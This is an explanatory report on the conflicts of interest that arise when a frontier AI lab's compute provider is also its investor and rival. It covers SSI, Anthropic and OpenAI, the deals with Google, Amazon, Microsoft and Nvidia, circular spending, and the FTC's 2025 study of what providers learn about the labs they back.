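# Conflicts of interest when an AI lab's compute provider is also its investor or rival

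## Supplier, investor and rival: three roles and the conflicts between them

Many frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, rent computing power from a compute provider, usually a large technology company such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Several of these providers also own shares in the labs they serve and build models that compete with the labs' own, so one company can be a lab's supplier, part-owner and rival at once. Such a company also learns things about the lab that governments and the public may have good reason to want to know.

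Google's parent company, Alphabet, appears to be supplier, investor and rival to Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. In April 2025 Google's cloud division announced that it would supply SSI with Google's own AI chips. That same week, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported, citing a single source, that Alphabet had also invested in the lab. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, which develops its own frontier models.

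### Training runs, AI chips and rented computers

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large collection of numbers. A training run is the continuous computation that sets them. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce it. This repeats, often for weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Using the finished model to answer questions is a separate job called inference.

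Both jobs consist largely of simple multiplications that can run in parallel, and AI chips are processors specialised for that. The most common are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs, which held more than 80% of the market when Reuters reported on SSI. Google's alternative is the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it at first kept for its own use and later began renting to outsiders. The newest generation of TPUs comes in two versions, one for creating AI software and one for running it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026). Amazon's own line includes a chip called Trainium.

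A frontier model needs tens of thousands of these chips in data centres, along with the power and cooling to run them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that labs often rent because building such a site costs a great deal up front and large operators can do it more cheaply per chip. In this arrangement, called cloud computing, the provider owns and maintains the machines, and the customer reaches them over a network and pays for what it uses. At the frontier, a single customer's work can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

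Few companies can sell computing power at the scale that major AI labs need. Google Cloud says that nearly all of these labs use its infrastructure, including for training. This is a marketing claim, but it suggests that labs often do their most secret work in a competitor's data centers. At a minimum, the provider knows who is paying and how much of its hardware the customer is using.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

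"Conflict of interest" has a narrower meaning in ethics and law than in conversation. Much of the later work in medicine draws on a definition from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993). As quoted in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2018), the definition covers conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the judgment is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the decision-maker stands to gain, typically money. Wanting that gain is usually acceptable, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision.

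The philosopher Michael Davis holds that a conflict of interest exists when some interest of a person tends to interfere with "the proper exercise of his judgement in another's behalf". The legal scholar Anne Peters takes this definition as a starting point in *Conflict of interest as a cross-cutting problem of governance*. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis distinguishes two ways in which an engineer can let people down. She may not know enough to do the job, or she may know enough but be under pressures and loyalties that make her less likely to do it as a competent colleague would. A conflict of interest is the second kind of problem, and it makes her less reliable than she would otherwise be.

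The two accounts are compatible. A conflict of interest exists when someone's secondary interest tends to distort a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does so in a given case.

A conflict of interest is distinct from misconduct. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) classes cases where money actually influences a decision as a different kind of offence, such as negligence, abuse of power or bribery. The conflict exists earlier, in the circumstances. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a widely used American text on medicine, likewise treats it as a judgment about the situation and not about the person in it. This distinction is practical because outsiders can rarely establish why someone decided as they did, and the people who decide do not always know either. Saying that Google has a conflict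 of interest over SSI therefore describes Google's position and does not accuse anyone there of reading SSI's files.

Bias is a wider category than conflict of interest. A Google engineer may sincerely believe that TPUs beat GPUs, or that SSI's line of research leads nowhere. Those beliefs could bias the engineer's judgment, but they come from training and experience, and no policy can remove them. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) proposes several tests for a conflict of interest. One is whether the person could give the interest up, as a researcher can with shares but not with a discipline. Another is whether the interest pushes judgment in a consistent direction, as when industry-funded studies favour the funder's product.

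Davis is less sure which way a conflict of interest will bias someone's judgment. People who know they are compromised may overcorrect and treat a competitor too kindly, and Davis concludes that "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve." The evidence on sponsored research favours Bero and Grundy when a single sponsor funds research on a single product. A company with several stakes in the same lab looks more like the situation Davis describes.

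Commercial rivalry is a clash between two parties, whereas Peters confines conflict of interest to a struggle within a single person or institution that has to decide something for someone else. Google DeepMind and SSI are competing to build advanced AI first, and nobody expects either to look after the other. A conflict of interest becomes possible once SSI puts its work in Google's data centres and relies on Google's promise to keep it private.

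Not everyone accepts such a narrow definition. Peters reports that the sociologist Erhard Friedberg, writing in the same volume, rejects the distinction between a conflict of interest and merely conflicting interests. But under a looser definition, almost every business relationship would involve conflicts of interest, so the term would be of little use in describing this one.

### What each role makes a company want

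A supplier wants its customer to keep buying. Google wants SSI to rent more TPUs for longer, but customers at this level have other options. In July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership under which SSI would expand its computing power tenfold on Nvidia's machines, according to NVIDIA (2026). A supplier therefore has strong reasons to avoid annoying its customers and to keep their secrets, since being caught copying from one lab would frighten all the others. Suppliers do want some technical knowledge from their customers, but they may get it openly. The Nvidia agreement includes joint work on Nvidia's present and future hardware, informed by SSI's view of where AI is heading.

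A company that invests in a lab wants the lab's value to rise, so it has a reason to help the lab and welcome good news about it. If it learns of a safety problem, it may press the lab to fix it, since a disaster could wipe out its stake, but it would usually prefer the lab to do so privately. Investing is also a way to learn about a lab's work. Nvidia invested in SSI after what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research.

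A rival developer wants to learn from the lab or slow it down. Knowing which methods SSI has chosen to scale up could save a competing team months of failed experiments. A rival that supplies the lab's compute can slow it down without sabotage, because when chips are short, the provider has to decide whose orders to fill first, and its own researchers need chips too.

Heim and colleagues make the case for a possible fourth role, in which the compute provider gives a government or the public facts about the lab. Governments depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Compute providers could keep records of large customers, check some of the labs' claims and pass certain facts to the authorities, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. A provider in this role should want its reports to be accurate and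 on time, regardless of the effect on sales.

Suppose, for illustration, that SSI used Google's machines for a training run many times larger than any it had done before. Google's cloud business would bring in much more revenue that quarter. Alphabet's investment managers would see a sign that SSI's research was working and that its shares might be worth more. Researchers at DeepMind would badly want to know what SSI had found that justified the expense. A safety regulator would want to know that the run was happening and what precautions SSI had taken.

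These are different people in different offices, and most may never learn of the run. The executives who answer for the whole company, however, have to weigh all of their interests. Peters describes this as wearing two hats, and considers it especially risky when one role requires neutrality and the other requires taking sides. A provider that reported on its customers would be adding a neutral role to three that involve taking sides.

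Google's interests as SSI's supplier, investor and rival also conflict with each other. If Google used SSI's ideas in its own models, DeepMind might gain, but the cloud business might lose a customer and Alphabet's stake might lose value. If Google told a regulator something damaging about SSI, it would hurt its own cloud sales and Alphabet's stake, but it would also hurt a competitor. A rival therefore has a motive to report, and perhaps to exaggerate. Whether a provider with all three interests protects a lab or exploits it depends largely on which interest is greatest at the time.

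### Misuse and silence

The provider might misuse what it knows about the lab, for instance by passing training methods to its own model developers or timing its own releases around the lab's plans. Separately, it might stay silent about something outsiders ought to know.

Misuse of a lab's sensitive information harms the lab, which has a contract, lawyers and some ability to take its business elsewhere, though it may never find out about a leak. Silence about safety problems harms people who signed no contract and do not know what is being withheld. The evidence on misuse is also more direct. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published a study that covers partners' access to labs' sensitive information. Any conclusions about safety reporting have to be inferred from it.

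The remedies can also conflict. Tighter secrecy protects the lab from a prying competitor but, if taken far enough, leaves the provider with nothing to report.

Whether a provider's silence about a customer counts as a conflict of interest depends on what the provider owes, and to whom. Rodwin (2020), in *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest*, holds that competing interests are a conflict of interest only when they compromise an obligation. A provider that has promised confidentiality has an obligation to its customer, so the temptation to misuse that customer's information is a conflict of interest. But unless a law or public promise requires it to report on the customer, the provider owes outsiders no such account, and its silence is ordinary business discretion. Giving the provider a reporting role creates a conflict, because a government then starts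 to rely on what the provider says.

The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two real duties collide. In their example, a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease must weigh the patient's confidentiality against the safety of someone the patient might infect. A compute provider that noticed something alarming in a customer's training run would be in much the same position. It would have a real duty of confidentiality, but it would also stand to lose revenue by speaking. If it stayed silent, an outsider could not tell which was the reason.

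Thompson judges the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely it is to influence a decision and how serious the resulting harm would be. Influence is more likely when the money is large relative to the decision-maker's usual income, when the relationship is long and close, and when the decision-maker has wide discretion. The harm is more serious when more is at stake, when the effects spread further and when nobody independent reviews the decision. By this measure, a rule to report every training run above a fixed size would leave a provider much less room to favour a customer than a request to report "anything worrying".

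Silence matters most when a lab has released no product. Once a model is on sale, customers, researchers and competitors can test it and publicly report its faults. SSI has given them nothing to test. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, calls it "a lab with no product". SSI says it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that product does not yet exist. Outsiders who want to know how the work is going must rely on SSI itself, its staff, its investors and its compute providers.

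A compute provider's records do not depend on the lab's account of itself, but the provider may not be an independent witness if it is also an investor. At SSI the two roles overlap. Nvidia is both, and so is Alphabet if Reuters' source is right. The July 2026 announcement gives some idea of what companies in such an arrangement disclose voluntarily. It stated that SSI was about to get far more computing power and that its research aims at "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", meaning one that dependably acts as people intend. Nvidia had seen enough of that research to invest in it, but the announcement gave no details that would let anyone else judge the claim.

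## Who supplies, owns and competes with whom

SSI, Anthropic and OpenAI each buy computing power from several companies, at least one of which is also a shareholder in the lab. The terms change every few months. Amazon and Anthropic must publish figures for their investors, so the sums for Anthropic are fairly reliable. SSI publishes no accounts, and much of what is known publicly about its finances comes from unnamed sources.

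### Safe Superintelligence

Google Cloud announced its TPU deal with Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 9 April 2025, during its annual conference. DatacenterDynamics' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence to use Google's TPU chips for research* (2025) relayed a single-source TechCrunch report that Google Cloud was SSI's primary compute provider. Two people told Reuters that SSI was mainly using TPUs rather than GPUs. Days later, Reuters reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had both invested in SSI, which it said was valued at $32 billion in a funding round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Reuters could not establish how much either company had paid, and Alphabet, Nvidia and SSI all declined to comment.

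The evidence for Alphabet's stake in SSI is fairly thin. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) lists Alphabet among SSI's chief backers, along with GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm. SSI and Nvidia's joint announcement of July 2026 names four investors in SSI, but not Alphabet. However, that list is incomplete, because it also omits Nvidia, whose investment is the subject of the announcement.

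That announcement came on 27 July 2026. The companies called Nvidia's investment "substantial" but gave no figure. A person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026), and two people said it had come together within weeks. At SSI's 2025 valuation, $5 billion would buy roughly a seventh of the company, but the price Nvidia paid per share is not public. SSI also gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware. SSI expects the tenfold expansion to take 12 months, according to a post that Dina quotes.

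Google probably still supplies SSI with compute. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that SSI relied mainly on Google's TPUs until the Nvidia deal. An editor's comment in StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) adds that Google Cloud still provides them, but gives no source.

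If SSI meets its target and all of the growth is on Nvidia machines, TPUs will supply only about a tenth of its computing power by July 2027. But the expansion is a little over four months old, and Google may still be handling much of SSI's work. SSI could also use Nvidia chips and still rent from Google, since Google Cloud offers Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs and the July announcement does not name the company that will house SSI's new machines.

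### Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply Anthropic and have invested in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models that compete with Anthropic's Claude models.

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in about $8 billion before a much larger agreement in April 2026. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* gives the terms. Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met. In return, Anthropic made a cloud commitment (a contractual promise to spend a set amount on a provider's services) of more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Anthropic would get up to five gigawatts of capacity on Trainium chips.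 A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In November, an EconoTimes headline put the amount Amazon had invested at $18 billion.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth far more than it cost. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon valued the stake at about $74 billion in an April filing. Of this, $42.2 billion was in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and the rest was in non-voting stock. The $74 billion was based on Anthropic being worth $380 billion. By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which would make Amazon's stake worth $135 billion to $160 billion. Amazon does not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but outside estimates put it in the middle to high teens.

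Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for models from many developers. So Amazon benefits financially when Anthropic rents its chips, when businesses use Claude through Bedrock and when Anthropic's shares rise. Amazon's own Nova models compete with Claude for some customers.

Court documents cited by Nolan put Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14%, with a contractual cap of 15%. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion provided at once and the rest dependent on milestones. At a valuation near $1 trillion, each percentage point costs about $10 billion, so Google could hardly put the whole sum into shares without exceeding the cap, unless sales to other investors diluted its holding. Some of the money may therefore take another form, such as loans.

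Google's chips, called TPUs, account for about half of the computing Anthropic has arranged to buy. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on Google's chip sales, takes the figures from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic has signed five-year leases worth $161.2 billion for TPU systems through Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google. It has committed another $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, though the prospectus does not give the amount for TPUs. Anthropic also estimates that it could spend $125 billion to $150 billion more on TPU computing, with Google and others, from 2028 to 2031. Parekh puts the total at roughly $400 billion, of which about $276 billion is in signed contracts.

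Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, from October 2025, still called Amazon the company's "primary training partner and cloud provider". A year later, Anthropic had signed commitments for Google's chips and cloud services worth more than twice the $100 billion it had promised Amazon.

Google has also taken on risk for its chip customers. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on other companies' data centres if the tenants stop paying, up from $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025. The guarantees make it easier for smaller operators to build sites for TPUs, because lenders know that Google will pay if the tenant cannot. The $44 billion covers all such leases, not only those connected with Anthropic. But where a building depends on one lab's business, Google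 loses money if that lab gets into trouble, even if Google owns no shares in it.

Nolan values Google's stake in Anthropic at about $135 billion at the June price. Parekh reports that Google Cloud had an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the stake was worth about three years of the division's profits at that pace. By Thompson's test, a stake that large makes a conflict of interest more severe.

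Microsoft and Nvidia invested later and hold smaller stakes. In November 2025, they announced jointly with Anthropic that Microsoft had committed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must describe its business and risks in a prospectus filed on Form S-1. Anthropic filed its first public version on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press reported an offer price of $83 a share and a company value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

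The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of shares, Class N, held primarily by "strategic business partners". These shares carry the same claim on the company's value as ordinary shares but, with narrow legal exceptions, no vote. They generally convert to ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A provider can therefore sell its stake without a discount for the missing vote, though this doesn't settle whether it has influence while it holds the shares.

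The cover does not say which partners hold Class N shares, but Anthropic links them to Google elsewhere in the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google could buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the flotation price, in a private sale. At $83 a share, that would be about 120 million shares. Google had not used the option when Anthropic filed its amendment of 2 November. Any purchase would reduce the amount Anthropic could still draw from a separate Google financing facility by the same sum. Google was also selling Anthropic computing power.

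According to EconoTimes, the prospectus also shows that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments to its suppliers as of the 2 November filing. About $213.8 billion of this is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions that must be met first, leaving about $680 billion that is not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion and says it will need still more compute.

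Anthropic spreads this spending across hardware that includes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this makes it better protected against shortages than smaller labs, but notes that a contract for capacity is different from a data centre with power and permits. Using several suppliers also gives Anthropic alternatives if one treats it badly. It does less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on competitors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with it. Before the flotation, The State of AI, an industry website, warned Anthropic's business customers that the company's "supply chain and cap table run straight through its own competitors and partners". A cap table lists who owns a company's shares.

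### OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and cloud provider for years, and in October 2025 they renegotiated their relationship as OpenAI restructured. Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen, but the company's value has grown, most recently to a reported $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

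Unlike most provider-investors, Microsoft also has rights to a lab's technology. Under the October 2025 terms, it may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also has rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The same agreement freed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence independently. Microsoft can therefore learn some of OpenAI's methods without misusing confidential information, as Google would have to do to learn SSI's.

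Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have loosened their ties further in 2026. The 2025 terms kept OpenAI's programming interface, through which other businesses build on its models, exclusive to Azure. Parekh writes that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models would be available on Google Cloud. This appears inconsistent with that exclusivity.

Nvidia sells to OpenAI, owns part of it and helps it borrow. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA & OpenAI*. Parekh reports that Nvidia has so far invested tens of billions. In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote at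 the time that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

OpenAI is nevertheless looking for alternatives. It began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025 but, after a new deal with Nvidia, said it had no current plans to use them. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, on terms that are not public. Parekh points out that OpenAI had also advertised for an engineer to adapt its most advanced models to TPUs for both training and inference, which suggests a serious commitment.

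If OpenAI buys the TPUs and puts them in its own data centres or a third company's, Google will be paid for the hardware but will not run the machines. Google will then have fewer ways to learn what OpenAI does with them than if it rented them to OpenAI.

Amazon supplies OpenAI as well, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore each have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close competitors. This creates a conflict of interest even for a provider that builds no models of its own, because it may favour the lab in which its stake is worth more when chips are scarce.

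### Suppliers with only some of the roles

SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and competes with it through xAI, which SpaceX owns and which develops the Grok models. The State of AI reports that Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX around $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through 2029. That is about $15 billion a year, more than the yearly average of its April commitment to Amazon. SpaceX is apparently not an investor in Anthropic, as Nolan's list of Anthropic's backers in June 2026 does not include it.

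Unlike Google, SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, so its main reason not to harm the company is the rent it receives. The agreement can reportedly be ended on 90 days' notice. If that applies to both sides, SpaceX could withdraw a large amount of capacity when Anthropic needs it, but Anthropic could also leave, and SpaceX would then need new customers for a very expensive building.

Nvidia supplies and invests in AI labs but has only a small model business of its own. It publishes the open Nemotron models largely to encourage people to use its chips, and it depends on the labs as customers. Besides SSI, Anthropic and OpenAI, it has backed xAI, according to Reuters, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Nvidia announced the Thinking Machines deal in nearly the same form as the one with SSI: Thinking Machines would install at least a gigawatt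 of Vera Rubin systems, and Nvidia would make a "significant investment". Nvidia has little reason to copy a lab's model, but it has learned confidential information about several competing labs.

Oracle, a large business software and cloud company, rents computing power to OpenAI and develops no frontier models. From 2027 it will also rent out TPUs that it buys from Google, making it the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them. A lab will then be able to rent Google's chips from an established company without putting its work in Google's data centres.

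CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out Nvidia hardware, has no frontier model either, so it can't use a customer's secrets to improve one. It isn't wholly independent of its supplier, though, since Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in it, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA deepens CoreWeave partnership with early access to Vera Rubin chips*. EconoTimes reports that CoreWeave had about $104 billion of unfilled orders by November 2026 and an interest expense of $640 million. Because it has borrowed heavily to buy machines and needs its customers to keep paying, it may be more reluctant than Google to upset a large one.

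The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026. "Supplier" includes companies that sell or rent out chips or complete systems.

| Lab | Company | Supplier | Investor | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Google | Yes, TPUs since April 2025; reportedly continuing | Reported; amount unknown | Yes |
| SSI | Nvidia | Yes, Vera Rubin deal of July 2026 | Yes, reportedly $5 billion in 2026 | Minor |
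| Anthropic | Amazon | Yes, over $100 billion across ten years | Yes, estimated at mid-to-high teens in per cent | Yes |
| Anthropic | Google | Yes, $114.5 billion for cloud services, plus TPU leases through Broadcom | Yes, about 14% in June 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Yes, $30 billion | Yes, up to $5 billion committed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | Yes | Yes, up to $10 billion committed | Minor |
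| Anthropic | SpaceX | Yes, reportedly $1.25 billion a month | None reported | Yes, through xAI |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Yes, $250 billion promised in October 2025 | Yes, about 27% in October 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Yes, roughly $600 billion through 2030 | Yes, tens of billions | Minor |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Yes | Yes, up to $50 billion announced | Yes |
| OpenAI | Google | Yes; reported plan to buy TPUs | None reported | Yes |
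| OpenAI | Oracle | Yes | None reported | No |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia | Yes, at least one gigawatt planned | Yes; amount unknown | Minor |

### Circular spending

In many of these deals, a provider invests in a lab, and the lab buys the provider's products. Commentators call this circular spending because some of the provider's cash comes back as sales.

In April 2026, Amazon agreed to pay Anthropic $5 billion for a larger stake, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on AWS over ten years. At an average of $10 billion a year, Amazon's payment would cover about six months of the bill. As Anthropic pays, AWS records the money as revenue and builds more data centres. Anthropic uses them to train better models and serve more customers, which increases its sales. New investors then pay more for Anthropic's shares, which makes Amazon's stake more valuable.

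In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, $12.3 billion of it from marking up its holdings after a funding round. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, observes that "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." When Anthropic's share price rises, notes that can convert into shares become more costly for it to honour, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz attributes a loss of about $80 billion in Anthropic's accounts to this effect and says that the business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

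Circular deals can make the industry look better funded than it is, because the same dollars may appear in several announcements. Askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, notes that Anthropic's May 2026 funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. A provider's growing sales may also make demand for AI look stronger than it is when the provider has funded some of the purchases itself.

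How much a compute provider's investment matters depends on where the rest of the lab's money comes from. Under the April 2026 terms, Amazon had invested or promised at most $33 billion, about a third of the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with AWS. The rest has to come from other investors or from Claude's many paying customers. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Amazon is financing a large customer, as manufacturers of expensive equipment often do, but Anthropic could pay much of its bill without Amazon's help.

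SSI has no revenue, so every dollar it pays Nvidia or Google comes from an investor. If Nvidia did invest $5 billion and SSI spends all of it on Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia will get its cash back and in effect will have exchanged hardware for a share of the lab. StorageNewsletter describes such deals as "compute-supply agreements wrapped in strategic equity". This is not improper. SSI gets machines it could not otherwise afford, and Nvidia bears the loss if the research fails.

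When a compute provider also invests in a lab, its interests as supplier and investor are closely tied. If a serious safety problem came to light at Anthropic and customers left, Amazon could lose cloud revenue and much of the value of its stake at once. Google could lose both and might also have to pay rent on data centres that TPU customers no longer needed. Nvidia is similarly exposed to OpenAI through its shares in the company, its server sales and its credit support in Ohio.

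## What the FTC's January 2025 study found about partners' access

Companies that invest in a lab and rent it computers also receive information about it, usually on terms that neither side publishes. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best public evidence of what they learn. The agency's staff obtained contracts, strategy papers and board notes from five companies. The staff found that providers had received models, development methods, revenue figures and plans for future computing from the labs they backed, but rarely said which provider had received what.

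### How the study worked

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions and supply documents, even if it does not suspect them of an offence. In January 2024, the agency sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency was looking at whether ties between these companies let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access".

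The orders concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. FTC staff chose these three because press reports suggested they were the largest of their kind. When the study was published, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

Each company had to hand over its agreements, including side letters, and explain every strategic reason for the deal. It also had to list the dates, subjects and participants of its regular meetings with its partner. FTC staff asked for any analysis of the deal that senior managers had seen, and for management documents since January 2022 on exclusive terms and privileged access. Employees wrote many of these documents for colleagues, so they had less reason to polish them than a press statement. The FTC's orders did not cover the safety of the labs' models.

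The companies supplied material until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. The FTC may publish what companies supply, but must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Staff therefore left most companies unnamed and blacked out figures, names and some whole passages. They cited nearly all of the internal evidence with the same footnote, "Respondent Document Submission", so unless staff described a document, a reader cannot tell whether the evidence comes from a passing remark in an email or a settled plan.

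FTC staff often used the phrases "at least one" and "multiple". The study covered only three providers, so "at least one" means one, two or three of them, and "multiple partnerships" means two or all three. The provider that saw a lab's weekly revenue may not be the one that exchanged engineers with a lab, and there may be no provider that had every kind of access.

### Models, methods and engineers

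Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, which FTC staff said includes models, training methods and source code. In some cases the provider could also test the technology or sell products based on it.

Staff also found that providers would get direct access to the specifications of the most advanced models and to the procedures for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, a provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of general data. A better pretraining method can save a developer a great deal of computing, so these insights are among the most valuable things a competing lab could learn.

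The providers' rights under these contracts are mostly secret, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has publicly described his company's rights. In November 2023, during a leadership crisis at OpenAI, he said that if the lab disappeared, Microsoft would "have all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing power and the data.

Documents alone may not be enough to reproduce a lab's work, because much of the skill in training large models is practical. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to join teams at the other, spend most of their time there and develop products together. One respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. According to another document, a company wanted senior data scientists and engineers to work with its partner on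 training, faster inference and new model designs.

Labs also met their providers regularly to fix problems that were blocking their work. FTC staff described this mainly as a benefit to the labs, which got better support than an ordinary customer could expect without paying extra. But an engineer diagnosing a training run that keeps failing may need to know a lot about the run, so even routine support could reveal some of a lab's methods, although staff did not report an example of this.

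### Revenue, customers and computing needs

A provider already knows what a lab earns on the provider's own model marketplace, since it handles the billing. It would not normally know what the lab earns from direct sales or through another cloud. The study found that at least one provider had access to data on a lab's direct business, including customer counts. One provider saw weekly revenue trends and updates about customers.

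At least one contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance information. One of the five companies called the labs' financial information "very sensitive".

Some of this access is normal, because an investor with billions of dollars in a private company needs to see its accounts. A venture capital firm might also ask for monthly figures, but unlike Amazon, it does not sell a competing model. If Amazon could see which of Anthropic's products were growing fastest, it would know where to focus its own Nova models. This example is hypothetical, as FTC staff did not say which provider saw the weekly figures.

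Providers also learned about the labs' future computing needs. One told colleagues that its partnership offered a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected that working closely with the lab would help its chips, networks and data centres compete against a rival.

Such knowledge is valuable because a data centre can take years to plan and build. A provider has to decide where to put it, how to connect the machines and which chips to install long before customers arrive. Advance notice from a leading lab makes those decisions less risky. It also gives the provider some idea of how quickly the lab intends to scale up its models, which would interest the provider's own researchers.

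### Outputs, chips and marketplaces

At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A model trained on a strong model's answers can pick up some of the same abilities. The provider wrote that this data could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge how much high-quality training data was worth. Another provider was interested in accessing its partner's data directly.

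In the published study, FTC staff described a plan by at least one provider to train on these outputs, but did not say whether the provider had carried it out. In its news coverage of the study, Verdict wrote more broadly that "some agreements" let technology companies do this.

Data could also flow from the provider to the lab. At least one lab sought, or planned to seek, training data from its provider's products and services. The large cloud companies have search engines, office software and other products that collect far more data than a lab could gather on its own.

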